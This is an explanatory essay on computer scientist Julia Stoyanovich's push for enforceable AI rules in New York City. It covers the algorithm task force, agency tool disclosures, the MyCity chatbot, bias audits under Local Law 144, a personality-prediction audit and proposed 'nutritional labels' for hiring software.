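# Julia Stoyanovich on AI regulation and AI risk

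## Who Julia Stoyanovich is and why she argues for enforceable rules

Julia Stoyanovich is a computer scientist at New York University, where she directs the Center for Responsible AI. She works in data management, studying how to build fairness, diversity, transparency and data protection into each stage of data collection and processing. Since 2017 she has also taken part in New York City's attempts to govern the software that agencies and employers use to make decisions about people. She wants the law to require disclosure and audits, and much of her case comes from watching the city promise transparency and, in her judgment, deliver little of it.

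Julia Stoyanovich has a doctorate from Columbia University and led a 2017 National Science Foundation grant on the foundations of responsible data management, according to her faculty biography, NYU Tandon's *Julia Stoyanovich*. She was teaching at Drexel University when New York Mayor Bill de Blasio named her to a task force on algorithms in city government, according to the university's announcement, *N.Y. Mayor Taps Drexel Professor For First Algorithm Quality-Control Task Force*. At New York University she became founding director of the Center for Responsible AI, with her colleague Steven Kuyan. She testified to the City Council in 2019 and 2020 and gave a statement to a US Senate forum on AI in 2023. According to NYU Tandon's *From Brooklyn to the United Nations* (2026), she spoke twice at UN headquarters in February 2026, and she runs public courses on AI and a program that pairs Ukrainian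 students with research mentors abroad.

Most of her policy work concerns automated decision systems (ADS). In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology*, Stoyanovich (2020) defined an ADS by four features. It processes data about people, helps make decisions that matter to their lives and livelihoods, and combines human and automated judgment. Its designers also say that it will improve efficiency and promote, or at least not hinder, fair access to opportunity. An ADS may or may not use AI.

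The software that assigns New York's children to public schools is an everyday example, and it needs no AI. Thamkittikasem's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting*, the city's first public directory of its algorithmic tools, describes the procedure. Each family ranks the programs it wants. The software puts every child forward for their first choice, and each program provisionally fills its seats with the applicants it prefers, for instance those with better lottery numbers. Children without a seat go forward to their next choice, where they may displace someone who holds a provisional seat. The process stops when every child has a place or has run out of choices. Officials add priorities, such as preference for children who live in a certain zone, or a share of seats for children who qualify for free or reduced-price lunches.

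Stoyanovich encountered this system as a parent. She complained in her Senate statement (*Statement of Julia Stoyanovich*, 2023) that the education department released lottery numbers as long hexadecimal strings. Her son's began with "a5", which is 165 on a scale of 256, or roughly the 65th percentile. The department could have told parents the percentile.

### The task force that could not see the systems

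The City Council first tried to scrutinize such systems with Local Law 49 of 2018. The law required the mayor to convene a task force, which then had eighteen months to recommend how the city should choose systems to scrutinize, explain decisions to the people they affect, find and address disproportionate harm to protected groups, and let the public assess how each system works. Mayor de Blasio convened it in May 2018. According to its final report, the task force had seventeen members and three chairs, all volunteers (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019). Some worked for agencies such as the Police Department, others for universities, civil rights groups and the technology industry. Their recommendations were not binding, and the city could withhold information if releasing it would break another law, interfere with policing or expose proprietary material.

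Eleven months in, two of the outside members took their complaints to the Council. Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019), in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, said that despite numerous requests the city had not identified "even a single system" to the people it had asked for advice. (Solon Barocas worked at Microsoft Research and Cornell University.) Officials had waited until the day before the hearing to suggest that they might provide two examples, and they gave no date. The city had cited privacy and security concerns. The two members accepted that these could sometimes justify secrecy, but replied that nobody could weigh them without basic details of an actual system.

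Stoyanovich and Barocas also said that the task force had begun to develop "ADS Cards", forms on which a system's developers and operators would give specific details about it. At the start of 2019 the city had the members abandon the cards, for reasons the two called unclear. They asked the Council to press the city for examples and, if it refused, to give members legal authority to demand them. They also asked the Council to allow more time if necessary and to supervise the process more closely. They warned that the report would otherwise be too abstract to use.

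The task force reported in November 2019, on the original schedule. By then members had reviewed four examples, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. They recommended a central office to guide agencies, more public education, and a process for assessing high-priority systems. They did not agree on a definition of an ADS. The law's definition was so broad that a spreadsheet with a summation formula might qualify. They also split over whether the new office should have enforcement and compliance powers, so the report recommended none.

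The missing information was partly to blame. The members wrote that they had sometimes reached consensus by choosing general recommendations over specific ones, much as the April testimony had predicted. But some members had opposed greater detail on principle, and more examples would not have resolved the dispute over enforcement. Not everyone agreed that the definition was an obstacle. According to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, Meredith Whittaker, a member who had co-founded the AI Now Institute, argued that the definition should stay broad because a tool's use matters more than its type. A city spokesperson told MuckRock that the report reflected "overwhelming consensus" on its key recommendations.

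De Blasio responded with an executive order creating an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. In Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), Rashida Richardson of AI Now, who edited a critical "shadow report" on the process, dismissed the position as a way for the mayor to look as if he had acted.

### What the city has disclosed since

The new officer published a list of sixteen tools for 2020, which the task force had never done. The city has published a list for every year since. The counts below come from Thamkittikasem for 2020, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* for 2021, and the same office's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) for the later years.

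| Year | Tools disclosed | Agencies disclosing any | Basis for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16 | 9 | Executive order, high-priority tools only |
| 2021 | 21 | 11 | Executive order, high-priority tools only |
| 2022 | 31 | 11 | Local Law 35 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 | Local Law 35 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 | Local Law 35 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 | Local Law 35 |

In February 2023, New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli published an audit of the city's AI governance that showed the 2020 figure was too low. According to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023), his auditors found that agencies had told the city about 23 tools in 2020, seven more than the public learned of. Some of the missing tools belonged to the Department of Probation, which had reported them and was told they did not need to be disclosed. The published table lists Probation as having identified no tools. The education department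 had not reported an AI product that writes personalized lesson plans. The Department of Buildings allowed facade inspectors to use AI, kept no record of which tools they used, and told the auditors it did not consider itself responsible for overseeing them.

Stoyanovich cited both the 2020 list and the audit at the Senate forum that November. She told the forum that New York had issued one roadmap after another but had disclosed few systems, partly because no independent body oversaw its transparency efforts. "The government remains unaccountable in its own commitment to accountability," she said. She asked Congress to learn from this and to have an independent entity enforce disclosure duties on both government and industry.

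The audit supports her argument for independence, because it took state officials, who do not work for the mayor, to find the seven tools. It also suggests why she asked for enforcement, because DiNapoli could recommend changes but the city could delay them. In an August 2026 follow-up, his office found that the city had only partially implemented the 2023 recommendations. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city still lacked a complete inventory, relied on agencies to report their own tools, and carried out some risk assessments voluntarily. Smart Cities Dive added that the city had not yet set requirements for approving AI tools or procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

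The table is evidence against her argument, since disclosure grew more than fivefold in five years with no independent enforcer. A city spokesperson pointed to the record number when the follow-up audit came out. It is hard to judge how much weight this growth deserves, because the reporting criteria changed after 2021 and agencies have presumably adopted more tools. Of the 58 agencies that took part for 2025, 39 reported no tools, and an outsider cannot tell whether they have none or did not list them. The city's criteria are also narrower than her definition, since they cover only tools that use machine learning, predictive analytics or something similar.

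The Council has since passed laws that require the administration to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026. In July, City Hall told City & State that the budget had six positions for it, but City Hall had announced nothing more by late August. Because the office will be part of the administration, it may not be the independent enforcer Stoyanovich had in mind.

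### Bridges, cars and medicines

Stoyanovich bases her case for oversight on engineering practice as well as on the city's record. In November 2020, when the Council was considering the bill on hiring software that became Local Law 144, she answered the objection that a city in a pandemic could not afford to supervise such tools. She argued that we would not sell food or medicine if we were unsure of its benefits and safety, or open a bridge or let a car onto the street without knowing that it is safe and works to its specification. "Algorithmic systems are engineering artifacts," she said, and they deserve the same treatment before anyone deploys them.

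She also concluded that the people who decide to use software must answer for what it does, because software has no common sense or empathy and cannot answer for itself. This conclusion doesn't depend on the bridge example, only on the premise that software is not an agent, which few of the officials she was addressing would have disputed. Her phrase "all of us collectively" is a problem, though. An engineer signs off a bridge and a manufacturer recalls a car, but a duty that belongs to everybody is easy to pass along, as the Department of Buildings showed with its facade inspectors. The principle can have an effect only if a rule names who is responsible for which system.

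The comparison holds in separating whether a tool works from whether it does harm, and in putting the burden of proof on those who want to deploy it. It is weaker on specifications. Engineers broadly agree on what a bridge must carry and how to calculate it, whereas the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force found no industry standard even for what counts as an ADS, and few if any established practices for governing one. This lack of agreement is a reason for caution about how soon a test could be ready, but it hardly counts against writing one.

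Failure is also harder to see in a model than in a bridge. The city's child welfare agency uses a model to pick about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year for extra review. According to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation, the model ranks cases by the likelihood of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. Abuse that nobody reports would therefore count as a good outcome, and if the extra review protects a child, the model's prediction will look like a mistake. A single test before launch would not have been enough either, since the agency retrained the model in 2025, partly because the agency's policies and practices had changed. Drugs are a closer comparison than bridges, because a drug's effects show up across a population and may differ from one population to another. Stoyanovich asked for evidence about the relevant population when she said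 that auditors should check whether a vendor had tested its hiring tool on people similar to New Yorkers.

Engineering tests also cannot show which goals officials should choose. The school-matching software can run flawlessly whether they favor children from the neighborhood or children from poor families. In the same testimony, Stoyanovich said that objectives often compete and that neither data nor algorithms can settle the trade-offs, so she calls for public debate about them. The analogy therefore gives her a minimum condition for using a system, but it cannot show that the city should want a system that passes the test.

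### The MyCity chatbot

The chatbot that New York launched in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules raised none of these difficulties, because the right answers were already in the law. That month the city also published an AI Action Plan, which contains 37 actions, according to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025). Stoyanovich said of the city's plans, "It really pains me to see that we're not very far along," in a comment reproduced in NYU Tandon's *The US has failed to pass AI regulation*. She noted that the city government had still not articulated any principles for governing AI.

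In March 2024 journalists reported that New York City's chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. *New York City’s AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024), an Associated Press story, reported that it was still doing so days later. The bot suggested that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites in it. "They're rolling out software that is unproven without oversight," Stoyanovich told the AP. Mayor Eric Adams kept the bot online and said that letting users find the problems was how technology gets built.

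The bridge analogy leaves out Adams's valid point that developers can correct software after release far more cheaply than engineers can rebuild a bridge. Whether that justifies a public trial depends on whom the errors harm in the meantime, and here they harmed the shopkeeper who followed the advice and the worker who lost a job over it. Stoyanovich called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible". The corrections were also limited. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city improved some answers, added disclaimers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the bot would take, but was still warning users about inaccurate responses early in 2026.

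The city took the chatbot down by February 4, 2026, almost two years after the first reports of its errors. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" at a press conference on the city's $12 billion budget gap and said it cost around half a million dollars. His spokesperson told The Markup that a member of his transition team had seen the news coverage and suggested that cutting the bot could save money.

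## What she wants audits of hiring software to test

A job applicant whom hiring software ranks 200th out of 300 has nothing to check the ranking against, and the employer may not either. Local Law 144 of 2021 made New York City the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Stoyanovich supported the bill but argued from the start that its audits would measure too little.

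### What the law requires

The law covers automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), meaning software that uses machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI to substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, interprets "substantially assist" narrowly. According to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs that output more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

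The employer or employment agency that uses the tool, not the company that sells it, must get the audit. Every year an independent auditor must calculate how the tool's results differ by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain the calculation in *Auditing the Audits*. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor finds each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate.

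Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Men, as the most-selected group, have a ratio of 1. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

Local Law 144 has no such threshold. It allows an employer to keep using a tool that scores 0.75, or 0.3, as long as the employer posts a summary of the audit on its website and notifies candidates. Other discrimination laws still apply. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. They may also pool data from several employers, or use "test data" when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant result.

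An employer that breaks the rules faces civil penalties of $375 to $1,500 per violation, according to Gibson Dunn (2023), another law firm. Wright and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Null Compliance* that penalties can accrue daily, so a single violation could in theory cost $547,500 a year. They also noted that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one system, one applicant or one job posting.

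### Why a coin flip would pass

In her 2020 testimony on the bill, Stoyanovich asked whether a hiring tool could identify promising candidates "better than a random coin flip". The impact ratio doesn't measure this. A program that ignored every application and gave each person a 40% chance of advancing would have a clean audit. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women applied, it would select about 4,000 of each, and the impact ratio would be around 0.99. With only 100 in each group, luck would matter more and a typical ratio would be nearer 0.87, which is still better than the ratio for the tool in the illustration above.

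A test might also predict performance well and still have a low ratio, because one group had less chance to learn the skill. Stoyanovich gave the example of math scores on the SAT, a college admissions test. Average scores differ between racial groups, and people often trace this to inequalities early in life. A low ratio is a good reason to investigate a tool, but the ratio does not show whether the tool picks better workers.

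Some auditors have come close to running the coin-flip experiment. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random-number function in the Python programming language. An impact ratio calculated from those scores describes the random-number function, but an employer could still post it as a bias audit of its hiring tool.

### What she asked for

In November 2020 Stoyanovich told the City Council that she was "in strong support of the bill", but that much work remained to make its audits and disclosures "more than a rubber stamp". She cited two cases that were already old. In a 2015 study, Google showed ads for executive job coaching 1,852 times to simulated men and 318 times to simulated women. Amazon's experimental resume screener had learned to penalize the word "women's".

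In March 2021 she made the argument in a New York Times op-ed, "We need laws to take on racism and sexism in hiring technology". She wrote it with Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Hilke Schellmann, an investigative journalist. After the bill became law, she testified in June 2022, November 2022 and January 2023 to DCWP, which was writing the detailed rules. She attached the two earlier statements to the last one, *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich* (Stoyanovich, 2023), and her demands had changed little since 2020.

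She wanted auditors to establish whether a tool works, by what criteria and on what evidence, and to report whether each feature it uses is relevant to the job. Some of the correlations a model finds come from noise or from bias in past decisions, so an employer may know exactly which features drove a score and still not know whether they are relevant. She was harshest about tools that claim to predict performance from body language and speech in a video interview, calling their premise "at best an elaborate random number generator".

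She also wanted audits to cover more kinds of discrimination. Age was the most prominent theme in readers' comments on the op-ed, she said, yet the law did not cover it. She objected that nobody had paid attention to disability during the rule-making and that the audits left out intersectional discrimination, which affects people who belong to two groups, such as Black women. The final rule partly meets this last objection by requiring figures for combinations of sex and race, but it still does not cover age or disability.

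Disability would be hard to add to the existing calculation because, as Stoyanovich pointed out in 2020, people with disabilities often do not report them. An auditor cannot calculate a selection rate for people the data does not identify, and would have to test the tool another way, for instance by trying to complete an assessment with a screen reader.

Finally, she wanted every audit to follow the same published criteria, so that employers could compare products before buying and the public could argue about the standards. By January 2023, the notice to candidates had replaced the bias audit as the part of the law she considered most important.

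### The audit of Humantic AI and Crystal

Her main evidence that hiring tools may not work is an audit she conducted with Schellmann and six other colleagues, including an industrial psychologist and a sociologist. The audit, published as *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022), examined Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer a candidate's personality from a resume or LinkedIn profile. Both score candidates on dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness (which Humantic AI calls "calculativeness"). Humantic AI also scores the "Big Five" traits, which psychologists use more widely. Employers can rank candidates by how well their scores match an ideal.

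The researchers tested whether the same person gets much the same score when only irrelevant details change, as the vendors had to assume. They did not try to settle whether personality predicts job performance. Psychologists call this consistency reliability. It does not by itself make a test useful, but a test cannot be valid without it, just as a bathroom scale that shows a different weight each minute cannot be measuring weight.

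They recruited 94 graduate students in technical fields at New York University, who supplied 89 resumes, 92 LinkedIn addresses and 32 Twitter handles. Between November 2020 and September 2021, the team ran different versions of this material through both products, trying to change one thing at a time. They compared each pair of runs with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both runs rank the candidates in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Following a psychometrics textbook, they took 0.90 as the minimum for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as desirable. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation among the traits each product scores.

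| What changed between the two runs | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the resume | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn link added to the resume | Not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| LinkedIn profile used in place of the resume | 0.233 to 0.526 | 0.177 to 0.712 |
| Same resume scored a month later | Identical | 0.962 to 0.998 |
| Same person's LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |

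Crystal's result for resumes against LinkedIn profiles is the clearest failure. The team scored both on the same day, within two weeks of receiving the resumes, so neither the software nor the students had much time to change. Humantic AI's figures in that row are probably inflated, because 57 of the 84 resumes contained some form of LinkedIn link and the product appeared to copy information from the linked profile. For the 27 students whose resumes had no link, the correlations ran from -0.310 to 0.297. The last row is weaker evidence, since students may rewrite their profiles in eight months, although a vendor that claims to measure personality would presumably want the score to stay the same when a student adds a summer job.

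The result she quoted most often to officials concerned file formats. Two students' steadiness scores on Crystal roughly doubled when they submitted a PDF rather than plain text, and two others' roughly halved. Humantic AI handled file formats well, but when a document contained both an email address and a LinkedIn link, it permanently associated the two, even if the address belonged to someone the candidate had listed as a reference. The researchers could change the score for a LinkedIn profile by submitting a linked resume containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial".

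They also tested whether one version of the input produced systematically higher scores than another. Humantic AI had several such shifts. Crystal had none, and its median scores barely changed from run to run even as individual students' rankings changed. An auditor under Local Law 144 who compares only group rates could miss that kind of error.

The study has clear limits, most of which Rhea and colleagues acknowledged. The sample was small and narrow. Some pairs of runs were four months apart, including those that tested the added LinkedIn link. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined, but they could not rule out that the company had then changed its product. They did not test the overall match scores, the written profiles or any hiring outcome, so the study contains no finding about discrimination. A good result would not have proved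 much either, because software that ranked people by the length of their surnames would pass every test in the table.

The results justify her conclusion that these two products, as they stood in 2021, were not valid instruments for choosing employees. An audit of two personality predictors is not enough to support her broader statement to DCWP that "many" hiring tools are inconsistent and arbitrary, but it was the only source she cited for it. The study does help her case that such audits are practical, since the team did it without the vendors' help for about $3,000 in subscriptions. Testing whether scores predict performance would cost far more, because only employers know how the people they hired turned out, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

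### Objections to mandatory audits

Vendors and employers spoke at DCWP's hearing in January 2023. According to the transcript (DCWP, 2023), Jason Albert of ADP, a payroll and personnel company, asked the city to let firms use their own staff as auditors if those staff had not helped develop the tool. He said outside auditing was a young industry and insiders understood the systems better. He also asked for a delay in enforcement, and praised the provision for shared audits because separate ones would burden small businesses. Nathan Mondragon of HireVue, which sells video interviewing software, objected to having to notify candidates ten days in advance. He said some employers now hire within hours, so New Yorkers would lose jobs to people elsewhere.

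The city did not adopt ADP's proposal on auditors. Stoyanovich's own paper contains an answer to it. Rhea and colleagues noted that internal audits are hard to trust because a company gains from passing its own audit. On cost, Stoyanovich told DCWP that employers already lose money on software that doesn't work and miss good candidates because of it. This is a fair reply for bad tools, but for a good tool the audit is an expense whose benefit is that the buyer can know the tool is good.

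Most speakers at the hearing thought the rules too weak. Shea Brown, whose company BABL AI sells audits, warned that employers would claim exemption by saying that the software's output was just one of many factors. Frida Polli, the founder of the hiring-software company Pymetrics, feared that the rules would not cover most hiring technology. Schwarz, testifying for the New York Civil Liberties Union, wrote in *Testimony Regarding Tackling Bias in Automated Employment Decision Tools* that the law "falls far short" of comprehensive protection. These critics mostly wanted the law to cover more tools. Stoyanovich's recommendations that day instead covered what auditors should examine and what candidates should be told, and she did not propose changing the definition of an AEDT.

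A more difficult objection is that audits may push employers back to human judgment, which could be worse. Anyone who wants to sue can use a published ratio below 0.8. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers were avoiding the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them for New York jobs. Polli told the hearing that human reviewers rely on stereotypes and implicit bias, but concluded from this that the city should audit more systems, including those with a human in charge.

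In 2020 Stoyanovich responded to the claim that human bias makes algorithms the only viable option. She said it was dangerous to take this on faith, because a system is only as good as the standards people hold it to. Her reply doesn't address what happens when an employer drops a tool that was fairer than its human recruiters. No law requires employers to publish their recruiters' impact ratios, so neither side can compare the recruiters with the software.

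But her demand for validity testing might ease the problem. Under federal law, an employer whose selection method disadvantages a group can defend it by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the number that could lead to a lawsuit, but it doesn't require them to collect evidence they could use in their defense.

### What employers did

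Wright and colleagues looked for the audits a few months after enforcement began. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

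These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer may have posted nothing because it uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or has an unfavorable audit it chose not to publish. The researchers called this uncertainty "null compliance". They also drew their sample largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates. Their students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants. Still, of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. That fits Brown's warning, though some of the 23 may have been right.

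The audits that did appear looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The researchers suspected that employers were publishing the favorable ones. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Gerchick and colleagues later gathered 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit contains many ratios, so this can be true even if most are high. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If all of those applicants had belonged to the group whose ratio was being calculated, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. On the milder assumption that they resembled the known applicants, 28% could have been.

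The State Comptroller then examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Because all 32 companies had published audits, the comparison is evidence of how carefully the agency checked, but not of how many employers were ignoring the law.

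Timko and Schmidt, who write for a firm that sells these bias audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that 311 told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer concerned. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer complaint procedures, stronger reviews of audits and more use of the city's technical experts. It refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors had found. In January 2026 DLA Piper was advising employers to prepare for stricter enforcement, but an employer that posts nothing and attracts no complaint has little reason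 to expect an investigation.

Stoyanovich's warning about a rubber stamp has held up well. One audit based purely on test data came with a dashboard that showed every result in green, and Gerchick and colleagues could find no failing result published by one auditor who issued pass marks. But much of what went wrong had little to do with how narrow the audits were. Employers decided for themselves whether the law applied, and the city seldom checked. A requirement to test validity would have met the same obstacles, and it might have given employers another reason to claim exemption, because audits would have been more expensive and more revealing.

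Her more hopeful predictions of 2020 have less support. She expected the law to help employers judge vendors' claims and to build trust among job seekers. But few employers published audits, and the students who searched for them found it frustrating. Wright and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell whether the law had reduced discrimination. Neither they nor Gerchick and colleagues tested whether the tools choose good employees. The published audits contain almost nothing about age or disability because the city never required audits to cover them.

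## Disclosure and public participation

Even a flawless bias audit would do little for an applicant the software has rejected, because it gives figures for groups and the applicant wants to know what happened to one application. In January 2023 Stoyanovich told DCWP that the law's notice to candidates was more important than the audit, although the rule-making had dealt almost solely with audits.

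Stoyanovich supports notices because people can act on them. Applicants who don't know that a tool will score their speech cannot meaningfully consent to it, and an applicant who stammers will not know to ask for a different assessment. After a rejection, applicants cannot correct an error in data they have never seen or contest a criterion nobody told them about. Stoyanovich also expected notices to help show whether the tools' predictions were valid. If an employer had to disclose that it infers steadiness from LinkedIn profiles, applicants and reporters could ask for the evidence.

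Local Law 144 gives candidates less than this. Fortune (2021) reported that the law would let them choose an alternative, such as having a human review their application. But Niloy Ray told the Wall Street Journal that employers need not provide one unless a disability entitles the candidate to an accommodation, according to the law firm Littler's notice *If Humans Won’t Read Your Résumé, Should You Let the Robot?* The law also doesn't require employers to explain a rejection, an omission Stoyanovich called "conspicuous" in her Senate statement.

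### One label before applying and one after

Stoyanovich wants employers to give this information in "nutritional labels", modeled on the Nutrition Facts panel on US packaged food. She proposed them to the City Council in 2020 and developed the idea in a September 2021 Wall Street Journal article, "Hiring and AI: Let job candidates know why they were rejected". According to NYU Tandon's summary of the article, *Hiring and AI*, candidates would first see a list of the hiring criteria. Rejected candidates would get a second list showing where they missed the criteria or compared unfavorably with other applicants.

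In her testimony to DCWP, she called the first a "posting label" and included a picture of one. This label summarizes the screening process so that job seekers can opt out of parts of it or ask for an accommodation before they apply. The second, the "decision label", also explains how the software extracted its information about the applicant. The table gives a rough example of each label for an invented bookkeeping job.

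| | Posting label | Decision label |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | At least two years of bookkeeping | Not met: the software found one year |
| Certificate | Preferred, because the job includes preparing tax returns | The software found none |
| Spreadsheet test | 20 minutes, timed | You scored 74; the median applicant scored 68 |
| Sources | Your resume and the test, but no video or social media | The software calculated your experience from the dates on your resume |
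| What you can do | Ask for extra time, or for a person to assess you | Send corrected dates within 14 days |

An applicant with five years' experience could tell from the decision label that the software had misread a date, which they could not have learned from an ordinary rejection email.

Stoyanovich set three requirements for a label. It must be comprehensible, which she defined as short, simple and clear. It must be actionable, so that an applicant who lacks a certificate learns that taking the exam for it might help with this job or a similar one. It must also be comparable across vendors and positions, which implies a standard format. She wanted job seekers to help design and test the labels, and employers to explain why each qualification is relevant to the job.

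Employers might learn something too, since in her view they often don't know what data their screening software uses. She hoped labels would help people agree on which decisions to leave to AI. She thought AI could match candidates to clear requirements but could not exercise discretion. NYU Tandon's *LinkedIn Recruiter needs a ‘nutrition label,’ researchers say* describes a study, led by her colleague Mona Sloane, that applied the idea of labels to a search tool for recruiters.

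The tests are harder to meet together than separately. In January 2023 Stoyanovich asked for information that was "comprehensive" as well as understandable. The bookkeeping label is both only because the imaginary tool has three criteria. A model that weighs hundreds of features of a resume has no such short list. In *Teaching Responsible Data Science* (2019), Armanda Lewis and Stoyanovich acknowledged that labels obscure a model's more complex aspects for brevity and do not make it definitively interpretable.

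A label can also be wrong. An employer might write "communication skills" when the model actually gives higher scores to long sentences, and no applicant could tell. Someone would have to test the hiring software, much as a laboratory tests food to check its label, so the notice Stoyanovich ranks first depends on the wider audits she also asked for.

### The school lottery number

In November 2023 Stoyanovich asked Congress to make disclosure mandatory well beyond hiring, starting with the federal government. She wanted people to know whenever they are interacting with AI or facing a decision that AI assisted, especially in employment, education, housing, credit and health care. She also wanted them to know what the system is designed to do and how it was validated against that goal. A job-search assistant might be designed to help someone apply for as many relevant openings as possible,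 or only for a few perfect matches, and users can't judge whether it works unless they know which. She said the same questions apply to simple scoring formulas and to generative AI.

Stoyanovich's example of failed disclosure was her son's hexadecimal lottery number, which helped determine his priority for admission to middle school. The education department had begun releasing these numbers only after public pressure. Parents needed just the first two of the 32 digits, because the other thirty change a student's position by less than half a percentage point. Hexadecimal is base 16 and uses the letters a to f for 10 to 15, so her son's first two digits, "a5", equal 10 × 16 + 5 = 165 out of 256, or about the 65th percentile.

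Stoyanovich said that parents were right to see the format as deliberately confusing. That may be unfair to the department, because the string has the standard form of a software-generated random identifier and carelessness would explain it equally well, though the effect on parents was the same. A percentile would have passed her first test if the department had also said whether high or low numbers go first. Families could then have estimated their chances at a popular school and decided whether to list some safer choices.

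### Whether labels would change anything

Supporters of Local Law 144 compared it to the city's rule that chain restaurants must put calorie counts on menus. Some evidence supports the analogy. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018), which proposed a label for datasets similar to the nutrition label on food, cites surveys showing that consumers widely recognize the food label and that it influences their choices.

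But someone who needs a job may have no other offer, and so can't respond to a label they dislike as a shopper would, by choosing another product. *Public Engagement Showreel*, a December 2020 report from the NYU Center for Responsible AI, quotes a New Yorker who took part in the center's events on the hiring bill: "I don't think I have a choice to not share my data." The comment weakens the claim that a posting label secures informed consent. Better reasons for having labels are that applicants can use them to ask for an accommodation or correct a date, neither of which requires giving up the job opportunity.

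Recent research on job seekers covers their attitudes more than their behavior. *Constructive Patterns for Human-Centered Tech Hiring* (2026) found that novice software engineers took a detailed job ad, with a salary range and a description of the project, as a sign of honesty. In *AI in Hiring*, Egan (2025) reported on a study in which 246 working-age Americans were generally skeptical of any employer's claim that AI can screen applications without bias. Applicants may therefore trust a label with specific facts more than an assurance that the tool has passed an audit. Neither finding shows that labels would change who applies, who complains or who gets hired.

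Stoyanovich also makes an argument that needs no such evidence. She told the Senate that disclosing the use of AI upholds human dignity and autonomy. On this view, people are owed the information even if it changes nothing for them. This justifies telling people that AI is involved, but it is less clear that it justifies the cost of a standardized label backed by a validation study.

Another worry is that applicants will game published criteria, and many would like to. At the center's library workshops in 2020, a core concern was how candidates could use the systems to their advantage, and the organizers offered tips on resumes. How much harm this does depends on the criterion. Earning a bookkeeping certificate because the label mentions it makes an applicant a better candidate, but hiding keywords in white text does not. Keeping the keywords secret would not fix a tool that rewards this,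 since it would still favor people who guessed them or paid for advice.

Some sound assessments need secrecy, but Stoyanovich's labels would name the skill a test measures without revealing the answers. Personality questionnaires are a harder case, because applicants who know that the employer wants conscientious people also know how to answer.

*Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) argued that hiring software companies use trade secret law to deflect accountability. A list of criteria reveals much less than source code, but a vendor whose product depends on its choice of criteria would presumably still object. Enforcement is a bigger obstacle to disclosure. Scherer (2024), writing for the Center for Democracy and Technology, blamed the failure of New York's law on weak definitions, transparency and enforcement, which in effect let companies opt out. If employers can decide that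 the law doesn't apply to them, they can skip a label as well as an audit.

### Labels for official statistics

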